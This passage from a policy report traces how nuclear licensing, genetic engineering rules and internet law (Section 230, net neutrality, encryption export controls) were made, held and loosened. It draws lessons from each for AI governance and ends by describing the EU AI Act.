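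The ADVANCE Act followed in 2024 with bipartisan support. It directed the NRC to review applications more efficiently, create a faster process for new reactors, and prepare for very small ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). President Donald Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 9 months to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations and 18 months to complete it, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. POWER Magazine reports that the order also limited the time for licensing decisions to 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for keeping existing plants open.

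The NRC planned 27 new rules. In April 2026 it relaxed the procedure for mandatory licensing hearings. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, and *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) suggests this may be the most consequential in a generation. In October, only a month before the order's deadline, it allowed applicants to use safety evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the War Department. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) calls this the first major change to the reactor rules completed under the order.

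In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the independent expert committee that advises it on reactor safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will now concentrate on novel designs and the most important safety questions. The committee's chairman supported the change.

AI companies' demand for electricity to run data centres, a popular explanation for the loosening, probably added to the pressure in later years but cannot explain the law of 2019. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed five years earlier, if its owner restarted it. Trump's order mentioned AI among the industries that reactors could supply. Concern about climate change and interest in smaller reactors also contributed, and it is hard to say which cause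 mattered most.

Faster licensing may not produce many reactors. An earlier revival began in 2007, and *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis 2011) reports that the NRC soon had 16 applications for 24 reactors. Utilities started building only the four AP1000s and finished two. Natural gas became cheap, and the single licence did not make construction crews more productive. It is also too early to know whether shorter reviews will make plants less safe. Benson's findings are a reason to watch for that, though they concern reactors licensed under the old system.

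The recent loosening makes nuclear regulation a weaker model for a permanent halt to AI. The strict rules lasted for decades partly because few people badly wanted new reactors. Demand for electricity was growing slowly, and utilities had other ways to meet it. Once demand revived, both parties in Congress turned against rules that had seemed almost impossible to relax. A halt to AI would probably face strong economic pressure from the start. Still, a delay of several decades would help anyone who needs time to make AI safe.

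The case also shows that an agency can be more settled than its rules. The NRC survived the reforms, and companies still need its permission to build a reactor. But a president ordered it to rewrite most of its regulations within eighteen months, rather than leaving change to its ordinary procedures.

### The five questions for nuclear power

| | American reactor licensing |
|---|---|
| How long until workable rules came? | 21 years from the act of 1954 to a separate safety regulator in 1975, though the AEC licensed reactors in the meantime |
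| How long did they last? | About half a century before the wholesale revision that began in 2025; the NRC itself remains |
| What held them in place? | Public fear, opponents' access to hearings and courts, and weak demand for new reactors |
| What changed or broke them? | Rising demand for electricity, new reactor designs, support from both parties and a presidential order |
| Did they do their job? | Partly: longer reviews went with fewer safety problems, but changing rules helped to make new reactors unaffordable |

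## Genetic engineering: from the Asilomar conference to gene-edited crops and babies

Laboratory rules for genetic engineering started strict and loosened within a few years, whereas American nuclear regulators added rules after each scare and rarely removed any. Genetic engineering means changing an organism's DNA directly instead of by breeding. It began in the early 1970s, when biochemists in California learned to cut and join DNA from different species, calling the result recombinant DNA. Genetically engineered crops followed in the 1980s. Since 2012, a cheap tool called CRISPR has let researchers edit genes at precise spots, including in human embryos. Laboratories, farms and fertility clinics now follow very different rules, although the underlying science is much the same.

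### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that contained tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure that he and his staff were safe, so he stopped the work. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

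In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Many protested, but all of them complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched precautions to four levels of risk. Researchers were to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench at the lowest level, and to work behind airlocks and shower before leaving at the highest. The statement also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, a safeguard that would still work if somebody was careless. It called for a few experiments to be put off, such as cloning the genes for toxins. Standards were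 to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved.

Some eminent scientists thought all this was unnecessary. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, interrupted to say that nobody could measure the risks. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the participants eventually accepted limits because they feared harsher federal regulation.

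### How the guidelines worked and why they loosened

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that gave each type of experiment two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required the kind of laboratory used for the deadliest germs. The biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a standard strain of *E. coli* unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required an altered strain of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the altered strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

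The guidelines came out on the day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban on recombinant DNA research, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Several states and towns passed their own rules. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. NIH staff drafted the first bill, mainly so that federal law would override state and local law, which is known as preemption. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a statute partly because he could revise them more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

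*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the changes to the guidelines. Under the revision of December 1978, NIH would publish each proposed amendment at least 30 days before an open meeting of its advisory committee, and the director would then decide. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. In April 1981 the committee discussed a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary, submitted by David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague. In July NIH exempted work with K-12. But in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

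NIH relaxed its rules on genetic engineering, whereas nuclear regulators failed to exempt even tiny doses of radiation. Experiments with bacteria were cheap and numerous, and within a few years they had built up a record of causing no harm. NIH could also change its rules without Congress, and the scientists whom the rules inconvenienced were well represented on the committee that revised them. Critics such as the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in NIH both funding and regulating the research.

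Scientists obeyed for several reasons besides conscience. NIH paid for the vast majority of the work and could withdraw the money, and scientists were used to taking direction from its committees. Only a handful of laboratories in the world could do these experiments in 1975 (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*), so a violation would have been hard to hide from colleagues. Accounts differ on why private companies complied. Johnson writes that most did so voluntarily, whereas the National Library of Medicine credits pressure from the FDA and other agencies. Both could be true, since a company that would one day need FDA approval for a drug had little to gain from defiance.

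*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the early guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, despite later lapses such as the 2014 accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But those scientists regulated themselves with a powerful funder behind the guidelines and under threat of stricter rules from Congress and city councils.

### What Asilomar left out

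GMWatch (2025), a campaign site critical of modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's objection that the Asilomar conference dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering. Participants did not discuss changing human genes or the effects of modified crops on the environment. Berg (2004) replies in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that these uses were still far off and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on the experiments people were about to do.

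A few weeks before the conference, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich.

The participants also left out biological weapons, which a 1972 convention had banned. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a prohibition because it considered the convention broad enough. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly running a large biological weapons programme. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

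Within their narrow scope, the guidelines look like a success. Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. He also accepted that the colleagues who had seen no danger were right. If so, the experiments never tested the guidelines on a dangerous organism, and nobody knows how well the guidelines would have contained one.

They are now about to change more than at any time since 1982. In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace them and took comments until 19 October (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The new policy would cover all biological hazards to human health, including natural germs and toxins, but would let a single member of a local safety committee approve some low-risk work. NIH would stop overseeing modified plants, according to the comparison in NIH (2026). It would still enforce the rules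 through its grants, and an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply them to all its research.

### Crops in the United States and Europe

In June 1986 the Reagan administration decided that products of genetic engineering needed no new law. Under its Coordinated Framework, the Agriculture Department would check whether a modified plant might become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency would handle plants that made their own insecticide, and the FDA would handle food. Officials were supposed to judge the product, not the method used to make it. The European Community took the opposite approach in a 1990 directive, which required special approval for any genetically engineered plant, however ordinary the plant itself was.

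American farmers began planting modified soya and maize on a large scale in 1996, and these varieties now cover more than 90 per cent of the country's soya and maize fields. Seed companies, farmers and grain traders therefore had much to lose from a stricter system. Shoppers had little to prompt them to object, because food with modified ingredients needed no federal label until 2022. The framework has survived disputes about its details. In 2020 the Agriculture Department exempted many gene-edited plants from regulation, but a federal court struck down that rule in December 2024 and the department returned to its earlier rules.

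European hostility to genetically modified food developed after the first products went on sale. In 1996 two British supermarket chains introduced a cheap, clearly labelled purée of modified tomatoes, and it sold well. But in the same year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of official reassurance, and trust in food regulators collapsed. By 1999 the purée was no longer on sale. European governments approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law required them to stop. In 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing, which it adopted in 2003.

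The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals. The ruling did little to increase cultivation. Farmers in the European Union still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain, and since 2015 national governments have been able to ban the cultivation of even approved crops.

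Policy feedback helps to explain why both regimes lasted. Few European farmers had ever grown modified crops, so few missed them, while organic growers and shops that advertised food free of modified ingredients gained from the restrictions. Livestock farmers might have been powerful opponents of the restrictions, but the EU kept approving imports of modified soya for their animals. Berg noticed that countries that kept modified food out accepted medicines made with the same techniques. Patients could see the benefits of these medicines, whereas the early crops mainly saved farmers work and money.

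### Europe's new law on gene-edited plants

Gene editing strained the European system. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and European law exempts the resulting plants from its rules on genetically modified organisms. In July 2018 the Union's Court of Justice ruled that those rules did apply to plants from newer methods of mutation. A breeder who used CRISPR to make a small change therefore needed a full authorisation, even if they could have made the same change with radiation without needing one.

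The European Commission now acknowledges that science has outpaced the framework, which dates from 2001. It proposed new rules in July 2023. Parliament and the Council of member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026, and they entered into force on 16 July. The old rules continue until the new ones start to apply on 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling. Before then, the Commission must settle the details of how breeders submit applications.

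The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the two categories the law creates. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the plants are exempt from most of the old requirements, though seed bags must carry a label. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. These still require a risk assessment and food labelling, and governments can still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

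Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. These traits made modified crops so common in America, so the European Union has loosened its rules while keeping the decision that mattered most to opponents. It did so through its ordinary procedures. The European regime was slow, but it looks more like a settlement that adapts than one that has collapsed.

Whether either regime succeeded depends on what it was meant to achieve. A large 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that modified crops were worse for human health than conventional ones, but it also found that the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds was a major problem for farmers. European rules gave shoppers a choice and governments a veto, while keeping out crops that were probably safe.

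### Heritable human editing

Heritable editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm cell so later generations inherit the change. Many countries forbade it before anyone could do it well. A Council of Europe convention prohibited it in 1997, and since 2015 the US Congress has used spending laws to stop the FDA from considering any trial. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Scientists were more permissive, and in 2017 the US National Academies accepted that trials might one day be justified for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

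In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the aim was to disable a gene the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had simple ways to keep a father's infection from reaching his child, so the girls bore the risks of editing for very little benefit. A third edited child followed. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also found that documents from an ethics review were forged. Several American scientists had known of the plan beforehand but did not make it public.

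Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but carried no serious penalty. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. An international summit in 2023 again declared heritable editing unacceptable for the time being, and in May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

Some investors, however, are funding research on embryo editing. Late in 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Cathy Tie, the founder of Origin Genomics in New York, hopes to show that correcting disease genes in embryos would do more good than harm.

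Research of this kind could weaken the norm against heritable editing, even though it breaks no norm itself. People who object to such editing only because it is unsafe would have no reason to object if it became safe. Restraint has also been easy so far because few people need editing. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Demand would be much larger if companies could offer taller or cleverer children. A small team with access to a fertility clinic is also far harder to detect than a nuclear reactor, as the births in China showed.

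### Asilomar as a model for AI

Cernea Clark notes that people have asked whether CRISPR and AI were each another "Asilomar moment". AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and drew up 23 principles, one of which is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the leading companies did not pause.

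AI today differs from genetic engineering in 1974 mostly in who funds and controls the research. No funder has the leverage over AI that NIH had over genetic engineering, because the leading companies pay for their own research, and they can drop their voluntary commitments when they choose. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas also includes firm control by a single institution among the conditions for restraint that are weaker or missing for AI. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar method would work elsewhere. He thought it had worked because scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a determined opposition formed. He expected it to fail where economic interests were strong or people disagreed about basic values, and both are true of AI.

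Evidence of safety would also be harder to interpret. K-12 was the same strain in 1981 as in 1975, so years of harmless experiments were a good reason to relax. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so the old model's clean record is weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

The anniversary meeting in February 2025, called "The Spirit of Asilomar", gives Berg's doubts some support. It brought 300 people to the same site, including activists, artists and many younger researchers. They published 27 "entreaties" rather than a joint statement, each backed by at least a tenth of those present. The most detailed one concerned the use of AI in biotechnology and proposed ways to assess risks and prevent misuse. Nobody debated editing human embryos. The organisers had wanted a broad conversation, so the lack of a single decision was partly their choice.

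Cobb, who took part, concluded that people must debate a technology before it makes money. He thinks it is already too late to do much about AI until its harms become overwhelming. His view is too gloomy as a general rule, since Congress made steamboats and airliners safer long after both were in commercial use. But owners in those industries wanted some of the rules, and the victims were easy to count.

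Asilomar is probably a better model for narrow questions raised early. Nobody can yet make or profit from "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, but dozens of biologists have already warned against creating it because people might have no immune defence against it. AI researchers could try the same with a specific dangerous line of research that few groups pursue. The NIH procedure for revising rules in public also seems worth copying, whoever writes the rules.

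### The five questions for genetic engineering

| | Laboratory work (US) | Crops (US) | Crops (EU) | Heritable human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long until workable rules came? | 3 years from the first gene cloning in 1973 | 3 years from the first modified plants in 1983 | 7 years to the directive of 1990, and 20 to the labelling rules that ended the standstill | Many bans came before the technique |
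| How long did they last? | 50 years so far, with a replacement in draft | 40 years so far | 36 years so far; looser rules for some edited plants apply from 2028 | About three decades, with one known breach |
| What held them in place? | NIH money, shared norms and easy revision | Seed companies, farmers and little public attention | Distrust of regulators, national vetoes and few growers with a stake in change | Public aversion, safety fears and the alternative of testing embryos |
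| What changed or broke them? | Evidence of low risk | Courts and agencies disputed details, but the framework held | Gene editing and the court ruling of 2018 | He Jiankui's experiment led China to add criminal penalties; start-ups now test the norm |
| Did they do their job? | Apparently, though the danger was probably small | Largely for food safety, less well for weeds | They protected choice but kept out useful crops | Mostly, but they did not prevent three births |

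## The internet: platform liability, net neutrality and encryption

The internet, like genetic engineering, has never had a single set of rules. A short 1996 American law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post is still in force. Federal rules that made broadband companies treat all traffic alike were adopted and repealed as presidents changed, until a court blocked them in 2025. Export controls on encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret, lasted about two decades and then collapsed.

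### Section 230 and how courts widened it

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message posted by a user. The court reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it removed offensive posts. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress responded within nine months with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

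The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains the law's two main protections. Courts may not treat an online service, or a user of one, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Authors are still liable for their posts, and websites are liable for what they write themselves.

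Courts began to read Section 230 broadly after a case brought by Kenneth Zeran. In 1995 somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Zeran's phone number. He had nothing to do with them but received death threats. He argued that the company, like a bookseller, could be held responsible once it had received a complaint. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1997 and ruled that Section 230 bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to withdraw a post. Other courts followed and extended the immunity to search engines, online shops and algorithms that recommend posts. In 2019 one appeals judge complained that it covered activities "undreamt of in 1996".

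### Why Section 230 survived

The original law's immunity did not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property or communications privacy. Congress has added only one exception since, in 2018, for certain lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days. Three years later, Congress's auditors found that federal prosecutors had used the 2018 law's new criminal offence only once, which weakened the case for further exceptions.

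Section 230 has powerful opponents in both parties. Joe Biden called for its repeal in January 2020, and that December Donald Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because it left the law in place. The law has survived partly because its opponents want opposite things. The Congressional Research Service describes some bills that would push platforms to take down more harmful material and others that would push them to leave more up. Policy feedback also helped, because the law gives many groups besides the large platforms a reason to defend it. It protects Wikipedia, newspapers with comment sections and people who forward an email. Repeal would achieve less than its supporters hope, because the First Amendment would still block some of the lawsuits.

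Section 230 is therefore not quite a regulatory settlement, since leading politicians keep trying to overturn it. It has lasted thirty years largely because they cannot agree on a replacement. The bipartisan *Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) is meant to break the deadlock by repealing the law after a two-year delay. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a resolution supporting the bill, the deadline should get technology companies to negotiate. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses to test whether a law works, but this bill uses one mainly as a bargaining threat.

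### Lawsuits over design, and text written by AI

Courts have meanwhile narrowed the protection, although the statute has not changed. Plaintiffs increasingly sue over how a company designed its product rather than what users posted. In 2021, for example, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash.

Social media addiction is now the largest such dispute. The defendants are Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). The trial judge blocked some claims and allowed others, and Meta appealed before trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeal. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) holds that Section 230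 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid trial. A company that loses a Section 230 argument before trial must therefore usually wait for a final judgment before it can appeal.

Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that small services will have to fight expensive lawsuits they would eventually win, and will delete users' posts to avoid them. That could happen, but judges can still dismiss weak cases at the start, and another federal appeals court adopted the same rule in 2016. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues more convincingly that courts have done more than Congress to weaken Section 230 in recent years. A Los Angeles court had already returned a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section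 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's reply that she was addicted to other people's content, which Section 230 covers, and not to the platforms themselves. The Supreme Court has yet to decide how far the law reaches, having resolved a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations on other grounds.

Section 230 probably does not protect text that a chatbot makes up. It covers only information provided by somebody else, and under the statute anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information is a provider of it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it would not protect content created by ChatGPT, as Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* recounts. Justice Neil Gorsuch has expressed a similar view, according to Crowell & Moring's *Section 230 Reform*. The opposing argument is that a model draws on other people's text to answer a user's prompt, so its output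 resembles a search engine's summary. This is plausible when the model closely follows a source, but much less so when it invents an accusation.

In an early case on AI developers' liability, a Delaware judge in July 2026 let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over a chatbot that, he alleges, spread false accusations of sexual assault about him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this stage on ordinary precedents. If other courts do the same, AI companies will develop under the common law of defamation and negligence, as Dickinson and Frazier would like, without the liability shield that early websites had.

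### Net neutrality: one old statute, two readings

Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband company should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. The company should not block a website, slow down a competitor's video service or sell faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could impose such rules only if broadband belonged in a legal category that allowed them.

The Communications Act, as amended in 1996, distinguishes two kinds of service. A telecommunications service carries the customer's information unchanged between points the customer chooses, as a telephone line does. Its provider is a common carrier, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. An information service offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC may not treat its provider as a common carrier. Broadband partly fits both descriptions, because it transmits data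 and also comes with features such as the system that looks up web addresses.

In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, the more lightly regulated category. The Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and upheld that choice in 2005 under *Chevron* deference, the doctrine then in force, by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The doctrine also allowed an agency to change its reading later. When the FCC tried to ban blocking and discrimination while still classifying broadband as an information service, an appeals court struck down the core of the rules in 2014.

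In February 2015, under Barack Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned providers from blocking traffic, slowing it or prioritizing it for payment. An appeals court upheld this in 2016. In December 2017, under Trump, the agency returned broadband to a more lightly regulated category and repealed the bans, and an appeals court upheld most of that decision. In April 2024, under Biden, the FCC restored the 2015 approach. All three votes were three to two along party lines, because the president's party normally holds three of the agency's five seats.

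The cycle ended because judges stopped deferring to the FCC. In June 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* and told courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that broadband is an information service and set aside the 2024 rules, which it had already suspended. Supporters of the rules chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court. A future FCC will probably need a new statute to restore the rules.

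Congress could have settled the question at any time. The Senate voted to restore the 2015 rules in 2018 and the House did so in 2019, but the two votes fell in different Congresses. Few people had a strong reason to press for a law. The worst predictions about repeal did not come true, perhaps partly because companies expected the rules to return, and the effect of regulation on broadband investment remains disputed. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 and has enforced it since 2021. The appeals court that upheld the federal repeal had refused to let the FCC override all such state laws, because an agency that disclaims the power to regulate broadband has little basis for stopping states from doing so.

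The National Institutes of Health's genetic engineering rules were easy to revise, which helped the agency relax them as evidence of safety came in. The same flexibility made the FCC's broadband rules less stable, because a change in the commission's majority led it to change the rules.

### How governments lost control of encryption

Until the 1970s strong encryption was almost entirely a government business. Then academics with public funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the funding and failed. The NSA then invoked arms export rules, and the secretary of an engineering society received a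 warning that a conference on cryptography would break them. After bad publicity and congressional hearings, the NSA began talking to universities in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research.

Encryption products remained under stricter control. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the 1990s the government generally allowed exports of software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers.

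In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that police needed to identify the right key. Hardly anyone outside government bought the chip.

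The export rules were also becoming hard to defend in court. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Another programmer, Philip Karn, learned that he could export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student, argued that source code was speech. A trial judge agreed in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999, but the appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case.

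In late 1996 the US government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

The controls on encryption failed partly because anyone could copy the code for free. Banks and online shops also needed encryption that worked, so the controls hurt businesses far outside the software industry. Foreign companies could also supply what American ones could not. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. British machine builders had similarly complained in the 1840s that Belgian competitors were selling machines they themselves could not.

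Vermeer calls the episode a cautionary tale. He accepts that the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the users who worried the NSA most could still get it. The controls also weakened American security, because software designers kept weak "export-grade" options in their products. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using them. His verdict is fair overall, though perhaps a little harsh if the policy is judged by its own aims. Keeping ordinary products weak for two decades must have made much foreign traffic easier to read, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how valuable that was.

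### Government access in 2025 and 2026

Governments have since shifted from restricting exports of encryption to seeking access to encrypted data. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, potentially including those of users abroad. Instead of building a way in, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers in February. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had backed down. Within weeks, according to press reports, Britain issued a new order limited to British users.

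Since 2022 the European Union has debated a proposal to make messaging services scan for images of child abuse, which would require them to inspect messages before encrypting them. In November 2025 its governments dropped compulsory scanning from their joint position, then entered negotiations with the European Parliament. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety bills in the United States, included new rules on encrypted communications.

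Police argue that encryption hides serious crimes from investigators with a warrant. Cryptographers reply that criminals and foreign spies would exploit any way in built for police. The cryptographers' argument gained force in 2024, when American officials revealed that Chinese hackers had entered telephone networks and reached systems used for lawful wiretaps. The end of export controls settled whether companies may sell strong encryption, but governments' power to demand a way around it remains in dispute.

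### When AI would resemble encryption

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies, on characteristics that he thinks affect how well governments can control them.

| | Security or safety risks | Military and civilian uses | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
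| Genetic engineering (around 1975) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

He uses "the internet" to mean its technical standards. The American government paid for the early research and then left the standards to engineers, who publish proposals openly and work by consensus. He considers this close to a best case for private governance, although it limited the government's power. The engineers once refused an American request to change their protocols to make lawful interception easier. This success is weak evidence about Section 230 or net neutrality, which concern what companies owe their users. Engineers can agree on a data format because everyone gains from compatibility, but there is no such shared interest in who pays for a defamatory post.

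If AI poses little danger, Vermeer would leave it largely to private standards bodies. If it is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, he thinks an international regime like the one for nuclear technology might suit it. AI would resemble encryption if people could create dangerous models cheaply on general-purpose computers. Governments would then have to control files instead of scarce materials, and strict limits would bring national security into conflict with economic interests.

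Today's AI has features of both, because training depends on specialised chips but a finished model can be copied. Unlike PGP, which ran on an ordinary home computer, a large model needs costly hardware to run at scale, so authorities might still control its use after losing control of the file. The free-speech argument may also be weaker, since programmers read source code to learn how it works, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights that way.

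The stakes also differ, because governments could accept losing the fight over encryption when its spread protected far more people than it endangered. If a freely copied AI model helped people make biological weapons, officials would be much less willing to give up on controlling it, even if the controls worked badly.

Vermeer recommends that researchers and trusted institutions build shared norms for AI that is both cheap and dangerous, as they did for genetic engineering. But a small group with its own computers would not answer to a funder like the National Institutes of Health. He also attributes the failure of encryption policy largely to a loss of consensus between government and industry. The order of events suggests that commercial demand destroyed the consensus, in which case more consultation would only have delayed the failure.

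### The five questions for the internet

| | Section 230 | Federal net neutrality rules | Encryption export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long until workable rules came? | Nine months from the Prodigy ruling | 13 years from the first classification of cable broadband to the rules of 2015 | Almost none, because arms-export rules already existed |
| How long did they last? | 30 years so far | Three years; the 2024 version never took effect | About two decades, to 2000 |
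| What held them in place? | Platforms and other beneficiaries, and opponents who wanted opposite changes | The FCC's majority and judges' deference to it | National security agencies and, at first, agreement with universities |
| What changed or broke them? | One new exception in 2018; courts now allow more suits over design | Changes of president, then the end of *Chevron* deference | Free copying, commercial demand, foreign suppliers and court cases |
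| Did they do their job? | Largely for the growth of online services; poorly for many victims of harmful posts | Unclear, because they were in force so briefly | Partly: they slowed strong encryption but left lasting security flaws |

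## AI laws from 2023 to 2026: what was passed and how soon it changed

Governments began writing laws specifically for AI only a few years ago, and several of the first ones changed quickly. A new president revoked the main American executive order on AI 15 months after it was issued. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the European Union postponed much of its AI Act days before the rules were due to start. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Attempts to override those laws have so far failed.

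### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product-safety law, so most of it regulates uses of AI according to their risk. The Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, but suppliers must manage the risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Suppliers of chatbots and other limited-risk systems mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Suppliers of most other systems have no new duties.

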